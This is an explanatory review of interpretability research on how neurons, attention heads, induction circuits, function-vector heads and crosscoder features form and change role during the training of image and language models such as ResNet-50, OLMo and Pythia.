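Group ablations of this kind exist for image networks. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, trained ten copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. Their "neurons" were channels, each of which applies one filter across the whole image. They measured how strongly a channel favours one class with a selectivity index:

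$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the channel's average activation on the class that activates it most, $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average on all other classes, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A channel that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores nearly 1. If the two averages are 3 and 1, the index is 0.5.

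Average selectivity rose sharply within the first of 90 epochs (passes through the training images). It fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle parts of the network and settled at a lower level. It stayed high in the last part, as expected near the output, where the network classifies the image.

Ranadive and colleagues set channels to zero cumulatively, starting with the most selective ones, and repeated this at different epochs. In the early and middle parts of the network, these ablations reduced accuracy more in the first epochs than later, although the trend was less clear in one of the three modules they tested. Removing channels from the same modules in random order reduced accuracy by about the same amount at every stage of training. Even in the first epochs, it reduced accuracy more than removing the most selective channels first, so the selective channels never mattered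 more than ordinary ones.

An ablation shows what a network depends on at that point in training, but not whether early selectivity helps it learn. To test this, the team added a penalty on selectivity in the early and middle modules to the training loss. The penalty was 20 times the average selectivity index, so an index of 0.4 added 8 to the loss. By comparison, a network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a loss of 6.9. Applying the penalty from the start reduced accuracy for as long as it remained, but a network did almost as well as an ordinary one if the penalty was introduced after one epoch or later.

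Two results from Ranadive and colleagues weaken their conclusion that selectivity in the first epoch is critical to successful training. Networks that they pushed towards more selectivity in the first epochs also learned worse, so strong interference of any kind at that stage may be harmful. When they lifted the penalty on selectivity after four epochs, the network recovered by about epoch 20. A network can evidently miss the early rise in selectivity and still reach good accuracy, provided that the penalty doesn't continue.

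Quirke and colleagues liken these channels to their German neurons, but the parallel is loose. ResNet-50 is trained to output the class of an image, whereas knowing that a text is German only helps a language model predict the next token. ResNet-50 also trained on the same images 90 times. Its falling average doesn't track individual channels, so it doesn't show what any particular channel did after losing its preference.

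Selective channels mattered early and German neurons did not, but this difference may come from how they were ablated. Ranadive and colleagues removed channels in growing groups, while Quirke and colleagues removed neurons one at a time. Ranadive and colleagues cite work on image networks by Amjad and colleagues, in which selective neurons looked unhelpful in single ablations but group ablations could show that they were helpful. The German detectors may therefore have mattered as a group too.

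### Heads and feed-forward layers that change role in OLMo-7B

Early in training, most of OLMo-7B's feed-forward layers and many of its attention heads had one broad role in factual recall, and some later changed roles. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) compared about 40 snapshots from step 5,000 to step 200,000 with the finished model. It used 160 facts from ten relations, such as a country's capital or a film's director, in sentences like "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". It kept only facts that the finished model answered with high confidence.

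To find the components involved in each predicted token, the team used information flow routes. This method starts at the output and works backwards, keeping only the connections whose contribution exceeds a cut-off. Each component then receives an activation score, which is the average share of tokens whose route includes it:

$$A = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \frac{1}{|T(f)|} \sum_{t \in T(f)} c_{f,t}$$

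Here $F$ is a set of facts, $T(f)$ is the chosen tokens of fact $f$, and $c_{f,t}$ is 1 if the component lies on the route for token $t$ and 0 otherwise. The roles differ in which tokens and facts the average covers. A head qualifies for a role if its score is above 0.1, and a feed-forward layer if its score is above 0.9. A component that qualifies for several roles gets the broadest one, in the order of the table.

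| Role | Tokens counted | Facts averaged | Chance that a head keeps the role until the next snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Whole sentence | All | 95% |
| Entity | Subject and answer | All | 45% |
| Relation-answer | Answer | One relation | 72% |
| Fact-answer | Answer | One fact | 48% |
| Deactivated | None above the threshold | – | 96% |

Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 113 had an active role in the first snapshot and 423 in the finished model. General heads increased from 94 to 233 and still made up most of the active heads. Specialised heads also became more common, with relation-answer heads increasing from 8 to 78 and fact-answer heads from 11 to 99.

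Hakimi and colleagues also counted how often components switched roles between successive snapshots. The totals below add up their counts for each stage.

| Training steps | Snapshot comparisons | Head switches | Head switches per comparison | Feed-forward switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 9 | 474 | 53 | 19 |
| 50,000 to 100,000 | 10 | 725 | 73 | 26 |
| 100,000 to 200,000 | about 20 | 2,067 | over 100 | 66 |
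| 200,000 to 651,581 | 1 | 195 | 195 | 13 |

Each switch is counted separately, so a head that changed role and changed back counts twice. Switching became more frequent up to step 200,000, partly because more heads were active. The last row compares only the start and end of a very long interval, so it leaves out any change that was reversed in between.

The 32 feed-forward layers, one in each layer of the model, were always active and switched only between the general and relation-answer roles. Hakimi and colleagues report that many general ones switched to the relation-answer role around steps 35,000 to 40,000, when the model's accuracy passed 80%. Up to step 50,000, however, there were 12 switches into the relation-answer role and 7 back, a net shift of only five layers.

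The evidence for the link to reliable answers is this match in timing, which is loose. Accuracy reached 80% at step 25,000 for places and other location-type relations, but only at step 70,000 for people's names, and the shift in the feed-forward layers happened between those steps. Hakimi and colleagues say in their abstract that the model repurposed some components once it predicted answers reliably, but their conclusion says only that certain heads "may be repurposed".

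### What a changed label can show

A very small change can switch a head's role label, so a new label doesn't prove that the head has a new mechanism. For example, the relation between cities and countries has 14 facts. If every answer is one token long and a head is on the route for only one of them, its relation score is 1/14, or 0.07, and it counts as a fact-answer head. If it joins the route for one more answer, its score rises to 0.14 and it becomes a relation-answer head. If it instead dropped out of the first route, it would count as deactivated.

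Many of the recorded switches are between these neighbouring categories. From step 100,000 to step 200,000, heads moved from deactivated to fact-answer 427 times and in the opposite direction 402 times. Much of this switching could occur without any head learning a new task, if the heads' contributions hover around the threshold. Hakimi and colleagues found that moderate changes to the threshold left the overall trends intact, which is stronger evidence that the number of active heads grew than that any particular head switched.

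Sentence length also affects the labels. A head that contributes only to the answer token scores 1/7 over a seven-token sentence, which is above the threshold for a general head, and 1/12 over a twelve-token one, which is below it. Feed-forward layers, by contrast, are likely to count as general because the analysis treats the thousands of neurons in each layer as one unit, as Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge. Neurons inside an apparently stable layer could therefore have changed function unnoticed.

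The tracing method adds further uncertainty. Hakimi and colleagues argue that it avoids the complications of self-repair because it removes nothing from the model. But it also doesn't directly show what would happen without a component. *The Same But Different* (2024) uses information flow routes alongside path patching, a causal method that replaces selected signals with those from a slightly different prompt. It notes that information flow routes tend to find larger circuits with more generic components, which could inflate the general category here.

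A layer can also partly undo what the previous layer wrote. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers in five of seven model families tend to write partly opposing vectors. In OLMo-7B the pattern was absent at step 33,000 and visible by step 135,500, within the period that Hakimi and colleagues sampled. A component could therefore write a large contribution at both steps, and so keep the same label, even though less of that contribution reached the output at the later step.

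Ablating or patching a few of the heads that switched labels would test more directly whether their function changed. Hakimi and colleagues thought causal methods would take too much compute for 40 snapshots of a model this size, but two snapshots per head would be enough for a first test. If a head had changed from general processing to recalling capitals, ablating it at the later snapshot should impair predictions of capitals much more than other predictions, and ablating it at the earlier snapshot should produce a different pattern of damage. The team also couldn't repeat their analysis on Pythia, because its attention and feed-forward layers run in parallel and the tracing method requires them to run in sequence.

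## Attention heads that form in sequence and change function

Hakimi and colleagues labelled heads by when they contribute to a prediction, so the labels don't specify what each head computes. Researchers understand the computation of a few kinds of head well enough to recognise it from the attention weights. The best known is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text. It depends on the output of another head in an earlier layer, so its development during training shows how a circuit forms when one part can't work without another.

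### How two heads continue a repetition

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example sequence A B C A B, where the next token is C if the repetition continues. A previous-token head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the current position's residual stream, which then holds information about both tokens.

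| Position | Own token | Record of the token before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | C | B |
| 4 | A | C |
| 5 | B | A |

The induction head, in a later layer, acts at position 5. It compares the current token, B, with the records at earlier positions. The record at position 3 matches, so the head attends there and copies that position's own token, C, to the output, which raises C's score as the next token.

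A single layer can't normally do this, because position 3 holds no information about B until some head has put it there. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues note in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads occur in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones. They define an induction head as one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching) and raises that token's score (copying). With random tokens, a model can't succeed by recalling familiar phrases.

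An induction head can't find the right position to copy from until a previous-token head has recorded, at each position, which token came before it. But the induction head's copying component doesn't need these records and could develop earlier. A previous-token head may also be useful by itself, since a record of the previous token helps to predict trigrams. The mechanism therefore doesn't determine which part a model learns first, or which part delays the complete function.

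### A sudden change with almost no gap

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers throughout training. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, which becomes more negative as a model uses the earlier text better. In every model with more than one layer, most of this improvement came in a short period early in training. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss showed a small bump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* places the period between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training.

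When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads could form at a different time, the timing of the improvement in in-context learning shifted too. Ablating the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The team considered these results strong causal evidence for small attention-only models, but described its evidence for large models as mainly correlational.

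The German neuron took tens of thousands of steps to affect predictions much, whereas induction heads affect them almost as soon as they form. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) plots both the heads' formation and the model's predictions for a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters. Prefix matching improved abruptly, and the average rank of the correct token among all possible next tokens improved at about the same time. The share of correct predictions rose slightly later, partly because accuracy doesn't change when the correct token rises from 50,257th place to second.

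### Supplying parts of the circuit in advance

Checkpoints show when each part of a circuit formed, but not what delayed the other parts. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested for causes of delay by clamping, which means fixing chosen activations throughout training at the values they would have in a working circuit, so that the network has to learn only the remaining parts.

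In one study, a two-layer, attention-only transformer learned an artificial task. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by an arbitrary label, and then one of the characters again. The network had to give that character's label. Its accuracy first levelled off at 50%, as it chose between the two labels at random, and then rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

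For the clamping experiments, Singh and colleagues left only one second-layer head active and supplied different parts of the circuit from the start.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar plateau and drop |
| The whole first-layer part | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
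| Copying | First-layer part and matching | Short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
| First-layer part and copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth decline |
| First-layer part and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

The sudden change still occurred with a perfect previous-token attention pattern, so waiting for that pattern to form can't fully explain it. Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact: the first-layer part (which includes copying the previous token forward), the matching, and the copying to the output. Earlier accounts focused on the first two.

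They illustrate the interaction with a model in which three quantities have to reach a target product. In a version with single numbers and a target of 1, the loss and the push on $a$ are

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (1 - abc)\,bc.$$

If all three numbers are 0.1, the push on $a$ is about 0.01. If $a$ is still 0.1 but $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the push is 0.9, or 90 times as strong. Each part therefore grows slowly while the others are weak, and all speed up together. In this account, no part has to be complete before the next begins, and the whole can improve suddenly even though each part grows smoothly.

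Which part of the circuit causes the delay depends on the data. Adding more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding more labels greatly slowed copying but not matching. In this task, only the complete circuit reduces the loss much. In ordinary text, a previous-token head can reduce the loss in other ways, so it may form even earlier relative to the rest of the circuit.

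The full network also had more induction heads than it needed. Ablating any second-layer head except the strongest had almost no effect, and ablating the strongest lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The network reached 98% accuracy with the strongest head alone, and also with all the others but not the strongest. But networks trained with only one second-layer head learned the task more slowly, so extra heads can evidently speed up learning even if ablating them later has little effect. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) found that induction heads can also form at different times, with two developing several thousand steps apart in a two-layer model.

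### What sets the date

Aoyama and colleagues looked for the training settings that determine when induction heads appear in language models. They trained GPT-2 models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens each, and added Pythia models of up to about 7 billion. They dated emergence to the point where the prefix-matching score starts its climb. Model size made no significant difference. The number of steps $U$ and the number of tokens $N$ depended on the batch size $B$, in sequences, and the context size $C$, in tokens:

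$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad N = UBC = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. According to the formula, doubling the batch size makes induction heads form 23% earlier in steps but 55% later in tokens. Comparisons between models with different batch sizes therefore depend on which unit is used. For Pythia, which trains on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula predicts that induction heads start to form near step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. This is well within the learning-rate warm-up, which the formula does not account for.

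Repetition in the training text has a different effect. When Aoyama and colleagues increased the share of text chunks with repeated token pairs, induction heads became stronger but did not start significantly earlier. To find out when they fail to form at all, the team trained 60 small models on artificial text with the token-pair statistics of English. They varied how often a token recurs after an earlier pair, $P_A$, and how often the earlier continuation then follows again, $P_B$. The fitted boundary was

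$$P_B = 0.156 \times P_A^{-0.378}.$$

If such recurrences make up 10% of tokens, the same continuation as before has to follow about 37% of the time for induction heads to form. At 1%, it has to follow about 89% of the time. Induction heads therefore require reliable repetition, and higher frequency only partly compensates for lower reliability.

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) measured when attention heads formed in three models with about a billion active parameters each. One of them, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward parameters for each token. The test sequences contained a random pair AB and later a second A. A head counted as an induction head if it gave B at least 50 times as much attention as uniform attention would.

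| Model | First checkpoint examined (tokens) | At least three induction heads by | Share of training | Overlap of first and final sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2 million | 6 billion | 2% | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion | 23 billion | 0.8% | 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion | 20 billion | 0.4% | 0.29 |

These dates are upper limits because OLMoE already had its induction heads at its first public checkpoint, and Xu's main series for Pythia has no measurements between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. An additional measurement at step 1,000 found a Pythia head with 125 times the baseline attention, so at least one strong induction head had formed by 2.1 billion tokens. Xu's figures for the first heads conflict. In the text, Xu dates them to about 6 billion tokens in Pythia and 10 billion in OLMo, but a count of how early the final heads appear shows one in place by 0.5 billion in Pythia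 and 2 billion in OLMo. This conflict matters for the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, which puts the start of induction-head formation in OLMo 1B below a billion tokens too.

Xu's dates also don't show whether previous-token heads form first. Their milestone is a count of 30 heads, which OLMo reached only at 117 billion tokens, long after its induction heads. A single previous-token head could have supplied the record of preceding tokens that induction heads use much earlier.

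The leading head in Pythia 1B was active before it became an induction head. Xu measured how varied each head's outputs were with a participation ratio, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i)$, which roughly counts the directions the outputs use. Here $p_i$ is the share of the outputs' squared magnitude along the $i$-th independent direction. For this head, the ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 by 0.5 billion tokens, when its attention to the correct token was only a fifth of the baseline. The head may have had another function at that point, or its output may just have begun to vary with the input.

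### What happens to early induction heads

The last column of Xu's results gives the overlap between the first and final sets of heads, calculated as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The ability appeared early and remained, but the heads responsible for it changed. In OLMo, the overlap was low because other heads joined later. In Pythia and OLMoE, strong early heads also stopped being induction heads. One OLMoE head's attention fell from 156 times the baseline to the baseline.

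Xu found that some of these heads became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of what it is. Others became duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token rather than to the token after it.

Ablation showed that the heads differed in how much they affected accuracy after changing function. Removing three early Pythia heads together when they first appeared lowered accuracy on the induction test by 10.2 percentage points. By the end of training, all three had become attention sinks, and removing them had no more effect than removing random heads. The OLMoE head that fell from 156 times the baseline became a duplicate-token head, and removing it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. That was a large loss relative to the model's accuracy on this artificial test, which was only 4–5% at that point.

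That head is a good candidate for repurposing, because its old attention pattern faded, a new one appeared and the output still depended on it. Xu interprets the change as a move to another step of the same circuit. But the two-head mechanism that Olsson and colleagues describe has no duplicate-token step, so OLMoE may have a second route to the same answer. The sinks are harder to classify, because Xu tested them only on induction and they could matter for something else. Each model also comes from a single training run, and only OLMoE had duplicate-token heads.

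### From induction to function vectors

Some induction heads appear to take on a more abstract function and become function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of a task. For example, given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", a model can infer that the task is to name capitals. Adding the output of these heads while the model processes a prompt without useful examples can make it perform the task.

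Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured this ability with prompts containing ten worked examples. They averaged a head's output over correct prompts for a task, giving $\bar a$. They then shuffled the answers in a prompt, inserted $\bar a$ in place of the head's ordinary output, and recorded how far this restored the correct answer $y$:

$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

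Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for $y$. The induction score is the average share of attention that a head gives to the correct earlier token in a repeated random sequence.

Across seven Pythia models, induction heads emerged around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000, about 31 billion tokens later. Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or declined slightly, while function-vector scores rose gradually until the end of training. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

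The paper gives no count of the heads that changed, referring to "many" in the text and "some" in the summary of findings. It also doesn't give a step at which the two scores cross, but such a step would mean little because one score is a share of attention and the other is a change in output. The study covers only eight checkpoints per model, so the exact timing for individual heads remains uncertain.

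To find out which heads matter for learning a task from examples, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 trained models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. Because the two kinds overlap in behaviour, they also ran ablations that removed the top heads of one kind but spared the top 2% of the other. In these ablations, removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

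This doesn't contradict the ablations of Olsson and colleagues, because the two measures of in-context learning depend on different heads. Olsson and colleagues measured the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads affected this measure more than function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank with model size.

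Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about the heads that changed. Induction may be an early version of the function-vector mechanism, which then replaces it. Alternatively, these heads may combine induction with other mechanisms, which lowers their induction scores by spreading their attention over more uses. The first conjecture does not explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt find the second hard to reconcile with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads that have low induction scores.

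Accuracy on the example-based tasks began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did. Ablating the induction heads at around step 8,000 would show whether the model relied on them for these tasks before function-vector heads appeared. Suppressing induction throughout training, which clamping makes possible in small networks, would test whether function-vector heads can form without induction.

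### The same algorithm with different heads

Individual heads can change function without an obvious loss of ability. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) examined this in Pythia models, mainly with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary".

In Pythia-160M, induction heads first detect that a name has occurred before. Larger models also use duplicate-token heads for this. S-inhibition heads pass this information on and steer later heads away from the repeated name. Name-mover heads then copy the other name to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

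The heads in these roles changed during training. Head 6 in layer 4 of Pythia-160M became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. On a different task, the model's main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a series such as "Thursday, Friday", weakened towards the end of training as a head in layer 11 took over more of that function. Performance on the tasks generally didn't decline.

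To test whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues identified the heads in each role again at each checkpoint they examined. For each step of the circuit, they then measured the share of the effect on the answer that passed through the circuit's heads, out of all the heads that could have contributed at that step. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these shares stayed stable once the circuit had formed. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads.

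"Algorithm" here means a set of roles and the connections between them, so the algorithm stays the same when one name-mover head replaces another. A new method based on other kinds of head would have lowered the shares. Smaller changes could still have occurred in the remainder, and the result concerns one simple task in one model family. Tigges and colleagues suspect that self-repair helps keep performance steady when a head drops out, but they didn't test this.

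Xu later found that induction also persisted in OLMo and OLMoE despite a large change in the heads behind it, which extends part of the claim to those models. The results are stronger evidence that the ability is stable than that the algorithm is, because Xu didn't measure the connections between heads, and OLMoE's duplicate-token heads may indicate that its algorithm changed.

The choice of measure can also affect which heads seem to belong to a circuit. *Ghost Heads Across Training* follows circuits for arithmetic and mathematical problems through the training of OLMo 3 7B, using two versions of activation patching, a method that replaces activations to test their effect. One version scores the model's most likely answer, and the other scores its whole distribution of answers. The two versions give similar results for most components, but some heads strongly affect the first score and hardly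 affect the second. Such a head could seem to join or leave a circuit under the first measure while its effect under the second stays near zero.

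## Features followed through 32 snapshots of Pythia

Attention heads can swap roles while the information they pass on stays the same. That information travels in the residual stream, so researchers can follow it there without knowing which head or neuron wrote it. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) did this by fitting crosscoders to activations from 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints. They used all 20 checkpoints before step 10,000 and 12 later ones. The activations came from the output of layer 6 in Pythia-160M and layer 16 in Pythia-6.9B, both middle layers.

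Results from the residual stream can differ from results about single neurons. If the signal that a text is German moves from one neuron to another below layer 6 and still reaches the stream, a study of neurons will show a loss in the first neuron, but a crosscoder will show no change.

### One set of strengths and 32 sets of directions

A crosscoder has a separate encoder and decoder for each snapshot $\theta$, but it produces only one list of feature strengths for each token $x$:

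$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta} W_{\text{enc}}^{\theta}\, a^{\theta}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^{\theta}(x) = b_{\text{dec}}^{\theta} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{\theta}$$

Here $a^\theta(x)$ is the activation vector of snapshot $\theta$ on the token. The encoder weights $W_{\text{enc}}^\theta$ combine the activations of all 32 snapshots, and $\sigma$ sets weak results to zero. The strength $f_i(x)$ of feature $i$ is therefore the same for every snapshot. Each snapshot has its own decoder vector $d_i^\theta$ for the feature, and the weighted sum of these vectors gives the reconstruction $\hat a^\theta(x)$. Training minimises

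$$\sum_{\theta} \lVert a^{\theta}(x) - \hat a^{\theta}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\theta}\sum_i \Omega\big(f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i^{\theta}\rVert\big),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on the size of each feature's contribution.

Since the snapshots share feature strengths, only the decoder vectors can differ between them. Suppose a recipe feature has strength 2 on some token, and the token's activation at step 100,000 contains a recipe component of length 3. A decoder vector of length 1.5 in the right direction rebuilds that component exactly. If the activation at step 256 has no such component, any nonzero decoder vector adds reconstruction error and increases the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. Ge and colleagues therefore take a small decoder norm at a snapshot to mean that the feature is absent there.

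In practice the norm stays slightly above zero even where a feature is inactive. This happens because the crosscoder activates feature $i$ at snapshot $\theta$ only if the feature's strength before thresholding, multiplied by $\lVert d_i^\theta \rVert$, exceeds a learned threshold. This rule prevents features from dying permanently at some snapshots. Ge and colleagues ignored norms of 0.3 or less when they counted how long features last.

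The norm is also relative, because the team rescaled every snapshot's activations to the same average length, $\sqrt{d_{\text{model}}}$, which is about 28 for Pythia-160M with its 768 dimensions. A feature's norm can therefore fall just because something else in the activations has grown. This happened in a GPT-2 model from Stanford CRFM, where large position embeddings at the start of training lowered the norms of features that were already there.

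The team trained each crosscoder on 800 million tokens of SlimPajama, a mixed text collection. The dictionaries had between 6,144 and 98,304 features for Pythia-160M and 32,768 for Pythia-6.9B. Even with shared strengths, a crosscoder reconstructed the activations at each snapshot about as well and as sparsely as an SAE trained on that snapshot alone.

### Before and after step 1,000

Most features followed one of two patterns. Initialization features had substantial norms at step 0, when the weights were random. Their norms dropped and recovered around step 128, then slowly declined. Emergent features had very small norms at first, which began to grow around step 1,000 (about 2.1 billion tokens) and peaked at various later points. Some emergent features appeared only late in training. The share of each type varied by layer, and most features in Pythia-160M's first two layers existed from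 initialization.

Some emergent features grew abruptly and others gradually. The gradual growth fits poorly with Michaud and colleagues' theory that models learn everything in discrete steps, although a decoder norm measures how strongly a feature is present, not how much it lowers the loss.

Ge and colleagues also compared the directions of the decoder vectors and found that, for emergent features in Pythia-160M, the directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal. The directions kept rotating after that, but slowly enough that the final ones still resembled those just after step 1,000. The team calls this change a drastic shift in direction. That may be too strong for features that were hardly present earlier, because a vector with almost no length has no meaningful direction. One would also expect near-orthogonal directions if a feature was missing before, because two random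 directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero.

The turning point also appeared in two other Pythia-160M training runs with different random seeds and in the GPT-2 model. It remained when the crosscoder was fitted on different text or with only 16 snapshots. However, step 1,000 falls within the learning-rate warm-up that the Pythia runs share, so the warm-up could affect the turning point's timing, as it could for the German detectors.

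Ge and colleagues couldn't extend the test to BLOOM or OLMo because the checkpoints then available were too sparse or started too late. The early OLMo 2 1B checkpoints that Reblitz-Richardson used include step 0 and would allow a coarse version of the test. He and colleagues have since fitted crosscoders to the readout weights, again with 32 Pythia checkpoints, and used OLMo-2-7B to check another architecture.

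### How long features last

Most emergent features had norms above 0.3 at more than 60% of the snapshots. This is close to the maximum for a feature that first appears at step 1,000, which can be present in at most 21 of the 32 snapshots (66%) because the other 11 precede that step.

| First snapshot with the feature | Snapshots from then on | Longest possible lifetime, share of snapshots | Share of training steps remaining |
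|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21 | 66% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 63% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 17 | 53% | 97% |
| 14,000 | 12 | 38% | 90% |
| 47,000 | 8 | 25% | 67% |

A feature absent before step 1,000 can pass 60% only if it appears by step 2,000 and then misses at most one snapshot. If most emergent features really had near-zero norms before step 1,000, the result means they formed soon after that step and stayed until the end. The measure can't show whether features that form late also last, because they have too few snapshots left.

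This persistence contrasts with the German-detecting neurons in Pythia-70M, most of which lost their accuracy within a few checkpoints. Both findings can hold if signals often move between neurons but remain in the residual stream. The studies also used different models, and Quirke and colleagues selected neurons for one property, whereas the crosscoder learns any features that help it reconstruct the activations.

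### Simple features first, with exceptions

To test whether complex features come later, Ge and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features, using the ten passages on which each feature was strongest. The scale ran from 1 (a single word or token) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). Complexity had a correlation of 0.309 with the time of peak norm (p = 0.002, 95% confidence interval roughly 0.12 to 0.48). The link is unlikely to be chance, but it accounts for only about 10% of the variation in peak times. Peak time also differs from formation time, because a feature can appear at step 1,000 and keep growing for most of the run.

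In Pythia-6.9B, the team used simple rules to find three well-known kinds of feature:

| Kind | Rule for the 20 strongest passages | When they mostly appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | The preceding token is nearly always the same, but the current token varies | Steps 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Induction | Fires when a pair of tokens recurs, but not at its first occurrence | Steps 10,000 to 100,000 |
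| Context-sensitive | Fires more than 4,000 times in these passages, but on under 2% of all text | Steps 10,000 to 100,000 |

Ge and colleagues say that previous-token features generally form first, followed by induction features and then context-sensitive features. Previous-token features clearly form early, which fits the fact that induction heads depend on previous-token heads. The order of the other two kinds is less certain because they overlap so much in time.

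The induction features also form later than the induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads emerged around step 1,000 in the Pythia models they studied. An induction feature may form later because it represents something more specific than a head's attention pattern, such as a repeated passage of a particular kind. Some late dates could also come from the crosscoder, which can split one lasting feature into several short-lived ones.

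In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found three features (66688, 53542 and 42307) that all fire on long texts with repeated patterns and contribute to induction. Each appears and disappears abruptly during training, and no two exist at the same time. The team searched dictionaries of different sizes for features with similar decoder directions. From step 2,000 onward, almost exactly one feature for the concept was active at each snapshot, but larger dictionaries split the same period of training among more features. Someone who looked only at feature 42307 would wrongly conclude that the concept formed when that feature first appeared.

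The team reports that such splits are rare and mostly affect features that fire often. Context-sensitive features fire often by definition, averaging more than 200 activations per passage, so their late dates need the most checking. The natural check is to search earlier snapshots for features with a similar direction and meaning, as the team did for repeated text.

Ge and colleagues suggest that such splits reflect real but subtle changes in when a feature fires. In that case, the model gradually changes which texts activate the feature, without losing the concept or repurposing its direction.

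### Presence and use in subject-verb agreement

A large decoder norm shows that a feature is present in the activations, not that later layers use it. To measure use, Ge and colleagues tested Pythia-160M on sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", in which a phrase with a singular noun separates a plural subject from its verb. The metric $m$ was the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms. They compared each sentence $x$ with a version $\tilde x$ with singular and plural swapped, and estimated each feature's effect at each snapshot by

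$$\text{attr}_i^{\theta}(x, \tilde x) = \big[f_i(x) - f_i(\tilde x)\big]\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}.$$

The estimate is the change in the feature's strength multiplied by the metric's sensitivity to that strength. Because a neural network isn't linear, the team averaged the sensitivity over ten points between the two versions. They used 1,000 sentences and the largest dictionary, which has 98,304 features.

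By the chain rule, the sensitivity equals $\nabla_a m \cdot d_i^\theta$, the dot product of the metric's gradient with the feature's decoder vector. A feature can be strongly present and still score zero if later layers don't respond to its direction. Suppose its strength differs by 2 between the two sentences and its decoder vector has length 3. If the gradient has no component along that vector, the score is 0. If the later layers change until this component is 0.1, the score becomes 2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.6, although the feature hasn't changed.

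A feature with a decoder norm of zero necessarily has an attribution of zero, so this method can never find that the model uses a feature before the feature is present. It can still measure how long after a feature appears the model starts to use it.

The features that detect plural nouns emerged first among the main contributors to the correct verb form. Feature 18341 responds to plural nouns in general, and feature 47045 mainly to plural subjects. Feature 68813, which marks compound subjects and phrases that follow a noun, came later, as did features 50159 and 69636, which mark the ends of such phrases. Feature 69636 is more accurate than 50159. The largest contributor alternated among these three later features.

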